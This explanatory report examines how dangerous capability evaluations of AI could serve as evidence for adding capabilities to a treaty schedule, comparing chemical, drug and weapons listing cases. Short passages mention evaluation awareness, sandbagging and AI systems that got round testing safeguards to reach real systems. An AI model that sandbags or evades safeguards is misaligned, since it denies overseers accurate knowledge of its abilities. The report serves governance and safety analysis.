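# Dangerous capability evaluations of AI as evidence for treaty listing decisions

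## What are a treaty listing and a dangerous capability evaluation?

Some international treaties control the items on a list. The main text sets out what member states must do, such as ban production, or license exports and report stocks. An annex called the schedule lists the items to which those duties apply. Treaties of this kind cover long-lived toxic chemicals, narcotic drugs and endangered species. A listing is a decision by the member states to add an item to the schedule, which brings it under the treaty's controls.

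A dangerous capability evaluation, or "evaluation" for short, is a test of whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm. It might check whether the system can break into a computer network without human help, or coach an amateur through the steps of making a pathogen. AI companies run these tests on new models, usually before release, and a few dozen outside organisations run them too.

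No AI treaty with a schedule is known to exist. If states agreed to one, someone would have to convince them that an ability was real and dangerous before they voted to control it. Evaluation results are the most direct evidence of what an AI system can do, but companies developed many of the tests to decide how and when to release a product.

### How a schedule changes

Procedures vary by treaty, but in a common one, a member state, or party, proposes an item and submits evidence about it. A committee of experts reviews the evidence and advises whether the item meets the treaty's criteria. The conference of the parties, a meeting of all member states, then makes the final decision. The Stockholm Convention, which covers toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, uses this procedure. After a waiting period, the listing becomes binding and each party must make its own law comply. Some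 treaties let a party opt out of a listing if it objects in time.

Changing the main text of a treaty usually requires every state to ratify the change at home, which can take years. A schedule can be changed faster, which is a large attraction for a technology whose leading products are replaced every few months. But by joining, a state accepts future decisions about items nobody has thought of yet, so it will care a good deal about the evidence behind them.

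Proposals for AI treaties often start with a cap on the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes such a cap and concedes that it would not halt progress, since better training data and algorithms would continue to improve models within the limit. A schedule of capabilities would instead target what governments fear, but it would be harder to police. In discussing when to relax limits on AI, Finke notes that the more accurately a condition tracks the real risk, the harder it generally is to prove beyond dispute that someone has met it. The same trade-off applies to listing decisions. Inspectors can count chips, but they need a test to measure a model's skill at hacking.

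### One evaluation from start to finish

Researchers typically give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some of these exercises look for bad behaviour, such as lying, and others assess a company's safety procedures. A capability evaluation is narrower. An invented example, with made-up figures, shows the steps.

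Suppose an AI company worries about the **threat** that a criminal group with little technical skill will rent access to its new model and have it steal patient records from a hospital. Nobody can test that whole scenario, so the company's evaluators test only whether the model, starting with an ordinary employee's login, can take control of the server that holds the records.

They then build a **task**, a simulated hospital network of twenty machines with realistic weaknesses. They put a file containing a secret code on the records server. The model succeeds if it reports the code, so no one has to judge whether its work was good enough.

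Next, evaluators specify the **model version**. One product name can cover the model before safety training, the model after it, and the model behind filters that block suspicious requests. A refusal shows only that the safeguards held on that occasion, and the model may still have the skill, so evaluators who want to measure capability try to test a version that will attempt the task.

The model needs a **harness**, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. Here the harness consists of a command line, a notepad file and a spending limit for each attempt. The evaluators rewrite the instructions several times and raise the spending limit when they see the model stopping early. This work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, is called **elicitation**.

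A model does not do the same thing every time, so the evaluators carry out forty **runs**. The model finds the code in fourteen of them.

**Scoring** starts with the success rate, which is 14 out of 40, or 35%. Forty runs is a small sample, so a standard 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) extends from about 22% to 50%. Evaluators could accurately report either the 35% rate or the chance of at least one success in several attempts, which matters because a criminal who fails can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%.

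The last step is the **comparison with a threshold**. The company had decided beforehand that a success rate of 30% would call for stronger safeguards. The measured rate is above 30%, but the interval around it extends well below 30%. A cautious company treats the threshold as crossed and adds the safeguards. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described this cycle to NPR as testing, fixes, more testing, and then a decision about release. The results usually appear in a system card, the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model, though NPR found that there can be little detail about how the developer reached them.

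Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than without it. Evaluators might give sixty volunteers the task (or a safe stand-in for it) with the system's help and another sixty the same task without it. If 21 people in the assisted group and 9 in the other group succeed, the success rates are 35% and 15%, so the uplift is 20 percentage points. Uplift reflects the potential harm more directly than the score from testing the model alone, but it takes far longer to measure.

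Any of these numbers can mislead. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, reaches saturation when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish them. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently. The model, or the people who prepare it, may also deliberately lower its score, which is called sandbagging. A result lacks reproducibility if another laboratory uses the same method on the same model and gets a different answer. Repeatability, a weaker property, is agreement within one laboratory. Even a sound result may not be informative outside the settings of the test, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that it is.

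### A kind of ability, or a named model

Evaluation results could support two kinds of treaty decision, which require different evidence. In a capability-class listing, the parties add a kind of ability to the treaty's schedule, whichever model has it. An entry might cover autonomous network intrusion, defined as the ability to take control of an organisation's servers from an ordinary user's login without human direction. In a model designation, a body finds that a specific model, such as version 2 of a particular company's model, has an ability already on the schedule. Drug control makes a similar distinction. States put heroin on a schedule once, after a general argument about its dangers, and a laboratory then determines whether a particular powder is heroin.

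The hospital test is more useful for a capability-class listing than for a model designation. Fourteen clean successes in forty runs are strong evidence that an AI system can carry out this sort of attack, at least on a simulated network. For a capability-class listing, that may be most of what an evaluation can contribute, and it would hardly matter if the model had gone out of use by the time the conference met. The parties would still need other evidence about real networks and how much damage an attack would do. For a model designation with a 30% threshold, the same result settles little, because the true success rate could plausibly be above or below that. The developer would point this out, and would also ask whether the evaluators had tested the version it sells and whether the harness resembled anything its customers use.

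Designation also has to happen faster than listing. A conference that meets every year or two can debate a class of ability, but it could not consider each new model before release, so the parties would probably have to delegate designation to a smaller body.

National governments have already acted against named models. In June 2026 a US government directive required the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The episode raised questions about what evidence supported the restriction and how anyone could review it. Under a treaty, other governments would ask the same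 questions, whereas this case involved only one government and a domestic company.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

Governments have come closest to the idea of a capability trigger in an appeal that Alexander Stubb, President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Prime Minister of Norway, launched on 21 September 2026. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states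 to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Twenty-two leaders signed it at launch. They came from the European Commission and twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21. The United States and China, where the leading developers are, did not sign at launch, and neither did Britain or France. Stubb hopes to bring in the United States and China. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), he told POLITICO that he would personally like a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left the form open to avoid putting off governments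 that are wary of the UN.

The phrase about thresholds assumes that, before states meet, someone has set a threshold, tested a model against it and reported a result that the states believe. The Call has no binding force, defines no thresholds and creates no mandatory testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. Governments would have to negotiate all of that. Even if states did meet, they could issue a communiqué without listing anything.

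More declarations followed in November. France led one, which AI companies signed alongside governments (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). It is also voluntary, but one item bears directly on evaluations. The signatories said they would work towards a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers could compare models, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared. Later that month President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported it. He was speaking by video message to a summit in Barbados where António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked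 member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. The UN General Assembly's next step was an informal plenary on 15 December to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

None of this is a treaty negotiation, and governments disagree about which dangers matter. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a sharp split between richer and poorer countries over what makes AI risky, and a recent setback to talks on a binding treaty for autonomous weapons. A capability-class listing would force the parties to confront that disagreement, since they would have to name the abilities they considered dangerous.

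Separately, the United States and China announced in late September a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, as reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such exchanges could in time give the two countries some agreement on evaluation methods, but would not oblige either to believe the other's results.

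Formal commitments look unlikely. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in China that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

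### From a release decision to a treaty vote

The company whose model scored 35% wrote the task, built the harness, chose the number of runs and set the threshold at 30%. This is reasonable enough for a release decision, because the company knows how hard its evaluators tried and can loosen the safeguards next month if it has been too cautious.

If a state cites the company's result at a conference of the parties to support listing autonomous network intrusion, a delegate from a rival state has reason to doubt it. The company might have tested its own model too leniently, to keep it clear of controls. Or it might have exaggerated the danger, with its government's encouragement, because strict controls would freeze the field while the company was ahead. The delegate cannot obtain the model and repeat the test, since the company holds it and the company's home state may have a say in who else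 can test it. Even allies have had trouble getting access. Until October 2026, the US administration was blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The same article covers a letter in which some 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting.

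Finke observes that even when a treaty condition is clear, it may be hard to produce evidence that all the signatories trust. In this report, "treaty-grade" evidence is evidence that states would accept as grounds for a listing even if they distrust its source. The term has no legal standing. By that measure, the 35% is a poor starting point, because a company that the delegate has reason to doubt made every choice behind it.

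## What evidence do existing treaties require before they list something?

International law has no general rule on how much evidence states need before they add an item to a treaty's schedule. Each treaty sets its own criteria, and states have listed chemicals, drugs and weapons on very different kinds of evidence. The Stockholm Convention has an unusually detailed procedure, and its experts debate largely in public, so its records show what happens when some members of a review committee distrust evidence that others accept.

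### How the Stockholm Convention screens a chemical

Under Article 8 of the Stockholm Convention, the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee examines a proposed chemical in three stages, each under its own annex. Governments nominate the committee's 31 expert members.

Under the screening criteria in Annex D, the proposing government has to identify the chemical and offer evidence of four properties. The annex sets numerical thresholds for three of them, but it nearly always allows other evidence instead.

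| Property | Numerical criterion | Other evidence that can serve |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Evidence that the chemical is otherwise persistent enough to justify consideration |
| Bioaccumulation | Bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor above 5,000 in aquatic species or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 | High accumulation in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring data from living things |
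| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, if the chemical travels significantly by air | Worrying levels far from any source, or monitoring data that point to transport by air, water or migratory species |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data that indicate potential for damage |

A half-life is the time it takes for half of a chemical to break down. A bioaccumulation factor of 5,000 means the chemical is 5,000 times as concentrated in a fish as in the surrounding water. If nobody has measured this factor, the proposer can use log Kow, which describes how much more readily the chemical dissolves in octanol, a stand-in for fat, than in water. A log Kow of 5 means the chemical's concentration in octanol is 100,000 times its concentration in water.

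Under Article 8 the committee must apply these criteria "in a flexible and transparent way", and can accept computer modelling as evidence of transport. A chemical could in principle meet them on laboratory data and modelling alone, before anyone had found it in the Arctic or shown that it made a person ill.

At the next stage, under Annex E, the committee compiles a risk profile covering the chemical's sources, the harm it does, where monitoring has found it, and how people and wildlife are exposed to it. The committee then decides whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to lead to enough harm to justify global action. The screening criteria don't require this causal link between transport and harm. A chemical that poisons people beside a factory but reaches the Arctic only in harmless traces could therefore have all four properties and still fail at this stage.

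Article 8 adds that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding", but it does not specify what probability counts as "likely" or who has to prove what.

Annex F covers the last stage, a risk management evaluation, in which the committee considers substitutes, costs and the social effects of controls. Some numbers in a listing reflect these considerations more than toxicology. When the parties listed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins in 2025, they set a concentration threshold of 3% by weight. Several committee members later recalled that the figure was meant to make ratification easier, and Japan's member said it reflected what manufacturers could technically achieve, according to *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025), a summary by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks.

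The committee works by consensus but can, as a last resort, adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. The conference of the parties can list a chemical by a three-quarters majority if consensus fails, and the treaty requires it to decide "in a precautionary manner". By the time of the 2025 summary, the conference had listed all 22 chemicals that the committee had recommended. Governments have fought over exemptions rather than listings. At the 2025 conference, they added several exemptions that the committee had never reviewed. Timo Seppälä, Finland's member of the committee, said that some countries had examined their own uses of a chemical only after the committee had finished, and that sectors such as defence had not provided information.

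Recent listings distinguish between a class of chemicals and the particular substances in it, which resembles the difference between listing a class of AI capability and designating a particular model. The entry for PFOA, an industrial chemical, also covers related compounds, and the legal duty comes from the definition in the treaty. A separate, non-exhaustive list names substances that fit the definition, but only to guide governments. China's member, Xuezhi Xiao, complained that the legal status of such lists was unclear and that errors in them could lead to non-compliance.

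### The dispute over brominated dioxins

The convention has covered chlorinated dioxins and furans, highly toxic by-products of industry and burning, from the start. Switzerland proposed adding brominated dioxins and furans, along with those that contain both bromine and chlorine. These compounds form unintentionally when people burn waste in the open, recycle plastics or manufacture certain flame retardants. The review committee agreed that they passed the Annex D screening, as the UK government noted in its background to the revised risk profile. By the committee's meeting in Rome in autumn 2025, its Swiss member, Andreas Buser, had drafted a risk profile.

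Buser put the number of theoretically possible compounds in the group, or congeners, at up to 4,200, because bromine and chlorine atoms can attach to the molecule in many arrangements. Chemists have data on only some of them. He told the committee that congeners with four to eight halogen atoms (bromine or chlorine) definitely met the persistence criterion, that those with two or three probably did, and that those with one probably did not. He described the group as one of the most toxic the committee had reviewed. Many congeners had no toxicity data, so he estimated their toxicity from that of similar compounds with better data, a method called read-across. Measurements in remote places were scarce, so the case for long-range transport relied on the compounds' expected behavior in air and on the possibility that plastic debris could carry them.

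Xiao called the information "fragmented" and asked whether it could support a conclusion about the whole group. He suggested that only the congeners with four or more halogen atoms seemed to meet the persistence criterion. He thought that read-across could introduce uncertainty and that the evidence for transport was indirect. India's member, Amit Raj, pointed to a lack of experiments and of studies in human populations. An observer from Russia rejected modelling as a substitute for experiments and objected that the reported half-life was only an estimate. The observer correctly described the half-life as an estimate. In the supporting tables for a later draft by the POPs Review Committee, half-lives in air still come from software that estimates how fast each compound reacts in the atmosphere.

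Defenders of the draft answered many of these objections. An Austrian observer argued that read-across was acceptable because the brominated compounds bind to the same receptor as the chlorinated ones, which gave a biological reason to expect similar effects. Seppälä pointed out that the committee's own guidance already recognised plastics as a means of transport. The committee had prepared that guidance after an earlier argument about whether floating plastic and seabirds could carry UV-328, a plastics additive, over long distances. Buser conceded that the data were fragmented but said this was hard to avoid in such a large group. An American observer saw sufficient evidence for the congeners with four or more halogen atoms and suggested narrowing the proposal to those.

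There was also evidence from people and food. The BRS Secretariat, which serves the Stockholm Convention and two related treaties, cited eggs from electronic-waste sites in Ghana with up to 300 picograms of dioxin-equivalent toxicity per gram of fat, and firefighters whose blood serum held ten times as much brominated as chlorinated dioxin. These levels are alarming, but hens at a waste site and firefighters are both close to a source, so the findings do little to establish harm from long-range transport, which is what Annex E requires. Xiao similarly asked for evidence that ruled out local emissions.

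By the final day the members still could not agree on whether the group met the criteria for transport and for harm to human health. Raj cited studies stating that little was known about these substances. The studies were not in the draft profile, so the chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, ruled that the plenary could not discuss them because members had had no chance to review them. Zambia's member, Nosiku Munyinda, asked the objectors for evidence that the criteria were not met. Xiao replied that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted the proposal to move forward. He said he did not deny that the compounds travelled or harmed people, but he thought the evidence was not strong enough and mentioned the lack of studies on cancer in humans. When Munyinda asked Raj what further information would satisfy him, he referred her to the convention.

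Dawson proposed a compromise in which the committee would adopt the profile, collect more information and amend the profile later if necessary. Earth Negotiations Bulletin names fifteen of the thirty members present as supporters. A two-thirds majority would have required twenty if all thirty had voted. The committee had voted before, on the pesticide endosulfan, but Xiao opposed any vote, and Raj asked how the committee could adopt something without consensus. The committee deferred the decision for a year and set up a working group to look in particular at the link between long-range transport and harm to humans.

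It was odd that the proposal stalled over human health, because Dawson had confirmed that harm to either people or the environment would be enough. Buser said that all members had accepted the criteria except for one who disagreed on human health. IPEN, a network of campaign groups, argued in *Chemical Review Panel Delays Action on Highly Toxic Substances* that decades of strong evidence showed threats similar to those from chemicals under global bans. IPEN is an interested party, but it was right that the committee had a good deal of evidence. Xiao could accept nearly all of it and still object, because Article 8 rules out demanding full certainty but leaves each member to judge when the evidence makes harm likely. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in its daily coverage that on the last day experts were asking each other how many studies a profile had to cite before it was conclusive,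 which the treaty does not specify.

In February 2026, the working group produced the second draft of a revised profile, the POPs Review Committee's *Polybrominated dibenzo-p-dioxins and dibenzofurans and mixed polybrominated/chlorinated dibenzo-p-dioxins and dibenzofurans* (2026). According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, the committee was due to consider the profile on 21–25 September 2026 and decide whether the chemicals met the criteria for global action. Even a favourable decision would only open the Annex F stage, so the conference could not yet vote on a listing.

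### Drugs: expert opinion and resemblance

Two UN treaties control drugs, the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs and the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances. Under both, the World Health Organization (WHO) assesses a substance and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states, votes on whether to schedule it. WHO relies on its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, whose members serve as individuals and must declare their interests.

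Under the 1961 convention, WHO must find that a substance is liable to similar abuse and produces similar ill effects to a drug already on the schedules, or that it can be converted into one. Under the 1971 convention, WHO can also rely on similarity to a listed substance, or it can find that the substance causes dependence and acts on the central nervous system in specified ways. Whichever finding WHO makes, the 1971 convention also requires "sufficient evidence" that people are abusing the substance, or are likely to, on a scale that makes it a public health and social problem, so a forecast of abuse can support a listing.

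Isotonitazene shows how little human research a listing may need. Chemists developed its family of synthetic opioids in the 1950s, but nobody marketed isotonitazene as a medicine. It appeared in the illicit drug supply around 2019. When the expert committee reviewed it in 2020, it had laboratory data on how the drug acts on opioid receptors, animal data on its strength as a painkiller, and reports of deaths in which toxicologists had found it, but no controlled studies of dependence in humans. The committee inferred the risk from the drug's pharmacology and its resemblance to opioids already under control, and the commission scheduled it in 2021. If drug control had required the human studies that Xiao wanted for brominated dioxins, researchers would have had to give people a drug that was killing users.

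The 1971 convention gives WHO unusual authority by making its assessments "determinative as to medical and scientific matters". The commission may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors when it votes. A state that dislikes a finding can still vote against the listing, but it will find it harder to present its objection as scientific. In 2015 the commission considered a Chinese proposal to control ketamine, an anaesthetic that people abuse but that hospitals in poor countries rely on. WHO had advised against international control, and the commission postponed its decision.

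This arrangement works partly because states accept WHO as a scientific authority that does not sell drugs. States also have decades of experience with opioids, so the committee can infer a lot about a new compound from its resemblance to heroin or fentanyl. Such inferences would be much harder for a new AI capability with no controlled predecessor.

### Nerve agents: an attack and a chemical formula

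Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. In 2013, none was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. A former Soviet chemist had published accounts of them, but the treaty organisation's scientific advisers wrote in a report for that year's review conference that they had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed or what their properties were.

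In March 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, to check its identification of the poison. OPCW inspectors collected blood and environmental samples themselves, kept them under seal, and sent them to laboratories the OPCW had approved in advance. The laboratories confirmed Britain's finding. The OPCW published a summary but gave the agent's name and structure only in a confidential report to member states. It did not identify who had made or used the poison.

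Canada, the Netherlands and the United States then proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1, the list with the tightest controls. Russia, which denied any part in the attack, separately proposed adding further chemicals. In November 2019 the conference of the parties adopted both proposals by consensus, its first additions to the schedules since states drew up the treaty.

The Salisbury samples were excellent evidence about a single compound, but the new entries cover whole families defined by molecular structure. These families include compounds that nobody had used in an attack and many that perhaps nobody had ever made. The treaty's guidelines allow this because states may consider a chemical for Schedule 1 if it is closely related in structure to one already there and "can be expected to have" comparable properties. This is essentially the inference from similar substances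 that Xiao later questioned for brominated dioxins.

States could accept a generous inference about Novichoks because the chemicals have practically no peaceful uses, so listing a harmless relative by mistake would do almost no damage. Controls on brominated dioxins would affect waste disposal and the plastics industry, and Xiao argued that dedicated monitoring was costly and added little to the existing controls on other dioxins. AI capabilities are more like the dioxins. A model that can find flaws in software is useful to the people who repair it, and states that stood to lose from a listing would examine the evidence more closely.

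The Novichok decision also comes closest of these cases to treaty-grade evidence. Russia rejected Western governments' accusations but did not block the listing. The conference could list the agents without deciding who had carried out the attack. It also accepted Russia's additions alongside the Western ones, which suggests that bargaining as well as chemistry contributed to the consensus.

### Science before a trade tribunal

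Disputes under the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, show how adjudicators can review scientific evidence, although the agreement is not a listing treaty. It forbids governments to maintain such measures "without sufficient scientific evidence", except for provisional measures where the evidence is insufficient. A government whose exports suffer can ask a panel to decide whether another government has met this standard. In a case that the WTO's Appellate Body decided in 2003, Japan defended strict rules on American apples as protection against fire blight, a plant disease. It lost because the scientific evidence did not show that mature, symptomless apples were likely to spread the disease, and the rules were clearly disproportionate to the risk. Adjudicators look for a rational relationship between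 the evidence and the measure. In a 2008 ruling on hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body held that a government may rely on a minority scientific view if it comes from a respected source and has the necessary rigour. It also faulted the panel for consulting two experts who had helped to produce the assessments in dispute.

### Five tests for evidence

These regimes suggest five questions that a sceptical state could ask about any evidence for a listing, including a dangerous capability evaluation. None of the treaties sets them out as a list.

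Relevance comes first because accurate evidence can still concern the wrong thing. The Ghanaian eggs showed severe contamination near a source, but the committee needed evidence of harm at a distance. A relevant result must concern the property the treaty names, in the circumstances the treaty covers.

A method is valid if people other than its user have established that it measures what it is supposed to measure and how often its results are wrong. Benin's member of the Stockholm committee regretted that brominated dioxins lacked analytical standards, which are the reference materials laboratories use to check their instruments. Without them, it is difficult to know how far to trust a reading.

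Reproducibility, or agreement between laboratories, protects against one laboratory's mistakes, but laboratories can agree on a number that is irrelevant to the listing criterion.

Delegates also need open data, and they should be able to trace how the testers got from the sample or the model to the final figure. Dawson applied a simple form of this test when he excluded Raj's studies from the debate.

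Independence means that whoever produces or judges the evidence has no stake in the decision. Full independence is rare. For example, Switzerland proposed listing brominated dioxins, and a Swiss expert drafted the risk profile. Much therefore depended on the other members' scrutiny, though the arrangement is no sign of bad faith.

The regimes differ in which tests they apply strictly. The table's entries are judgements based on the treaty texts and the cases above, and another reader might change one or two.

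| Test | Stockholm Convention | UN drug conventions | Chemical Weapons Convention (Novichoks) | WTO sanitary agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Strict: harm must result from long-range transport | Strict on abuse and harm, which resemblance can help to show | Strict for the agent used, looser for its relatives | Strict: the evidence must support the particular measure |
| Validated method | Relaxed: models and read-across can count | Relaxed: case reports count beside laboratory tests | Strict for identifying the agent, relaxed for its relatives' toxicity | Strict on rigour, with no single required method |
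| Reproducibility | Relaxed: no repeat test necessary | Relaxed: no repeat test necessary | Strict for the samples, relaxed for the rest of the families | Relaxed: a sound minority view can be enough |
| Open data and provenance | Strict: members debate a shared written record | Fairly strict: WHO publishes its reviews | Strict on custody, relaxed on publication | Strict between the governments in dispute |
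| Independence | Relaxed: governments nominate the experts | Strict: WHO's experts serve as individuals | Strict for the samples, relaxed for states' proposals | Strict for adjudicators and their scientific advisers |

None of the four regimes is strict on every test, and a regime that relaxes one tends to rely more on another. The OPCW could withhold a formula from the public because its own inspectors had collected the samples and its approved laboratories had analysed them. WHO could recommend control of isotonitazene without human trials because the governments that vote on drugs accept its experts' judgement. The Stockholm committee accepts models and estimates, but it works from a shared record that any member can challenge. In 2025 that openness did not persuade the members who wanted stronger evidence.

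## What would an evaluation have to prove?

The proposal to list brominated dioxins stalled with evidence of dangerous properties but no agreement that they were likely to cause wider harm. A proposal to list an AI capability could stall at the same point. An evaluation yields a score, but the conference of the parties would be voting on whether the capability is a danger to the world. The proposing state has to connect the two with four claims, each of which depends on the one before.

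| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model passed these tasks | Logs of every run, including the failures, with the exact model version and harness |
| It has the ability the tasks stand for | Success on varied tasks that resemble the real activity, ideally from more than one evaluator |
| People or AI agents could use that ability outside the test | Trials with the kind of user the treaty is worried about, or tests against realistic defences |
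| Serious cross-border harm would become more likely | An account of who would attack whom, how much damage would follow, and what attackers can already do without the model |

A delegate can accept any of these claims and reject the next. Even a delegate who gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all four together only about a 66% chance (0.9⁴). Treaty drafters could shorten the argument by agreeing in advance that certain abilities are dangerous. A proposer would then only have to show that an AI system had one of them. But the drafters would have to settle the question of harm during negotiations, probably with less evidence.

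### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must map the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details and move between machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which evaluators use to score partial progress. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

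AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10.

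One completed run is almost enough to establish that a model passed, because a model is very unlikely to get through 32 linked steps by luck. Reviewers would still want to read the logs in case the model found a shortcut that the evaluators had not intended.

Establishing how often the model would pass is harder. Suppose that runs are independent and each has the same unknown chance of success. If the model completes three runs out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is about 7% to 65%, by the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) method. A model at the lower end would complete three or more runs out of ten only 2.5% of the time, and a model at the upper end would complete three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If the model completes six out of ten, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

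The two intervals overlap too much for these completions alone to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better. If the versions were equally good, a gap of at least three completions would arise by chance about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. AISI also had evidence from a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which only the newer version completed.

The uncertainty about the rate hardly matters for a capability-class listing. Even at 7%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts on similarly weak networks would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

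Failures are much less informative. A model with a success rate of *p* will fail ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. Ten straight failures therefore let evaluators conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 26%. To lower that bound to 1%, they need 299 straight failures, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. Even a 1% rate might not be reassuring, since an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

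The cost of 299 runs might be affordable. The median run of one OpenAI model on a later, harder AISI test cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and 299 runs at that price would cost about $50,000. More seriously, the 1% bound would apply only under the tested conditions. For The Last Ones, those include a particular harness and a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with a higher token limit, and more runs at the old limit would not measure the improvement.

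### Success, failure and exemptions

When a model completes a task, evaluators know that it can do at least that much. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a failure does not set an upper bound on a model's ability, because better software around the model or further training might have let it succeed. The paper gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In one test it exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With better software around it, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

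Cooling Tower, a network for testing attacks on industrial equipment, also shows the risk of a state treating a failed evaluation as proof of safety. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office computers. A month later the newer version, which had the same name, completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts.

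This asymmetry favours capability-class listings. To list autonomous network intrusion, the parties need to know that some AI system can do it, and one success in a sound evaluation shows that, however many other models fail. Designating a model that has succeeded is also fairly straightforward, provided the treaty sets no minimum success rate and the evaluators tested the right version.

An exemption for a named model is much harder to justify. Its developer would have to convince the parties that nobody, with any tools or budget, could get the model to do what the schedule describes. Evaluators' failed attempts support that claim only if they tried at least as hard as an attacker would. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle for misuse by people, because evaluators can work with a version that has no safety training while attackers cannot. Evaluators lose this advantage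 if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. They may also be unable to match a government's hackers.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains how a model's failures could be useful evidence. It proposes that evaluators first describe a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle. For biological weapons, the AI system might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. Evaluators can then design tests that are easier to run and that measure skills the limit eval requires. A model that fails these tests would very probably fail the limit eval, so evaluators would not need to run it.

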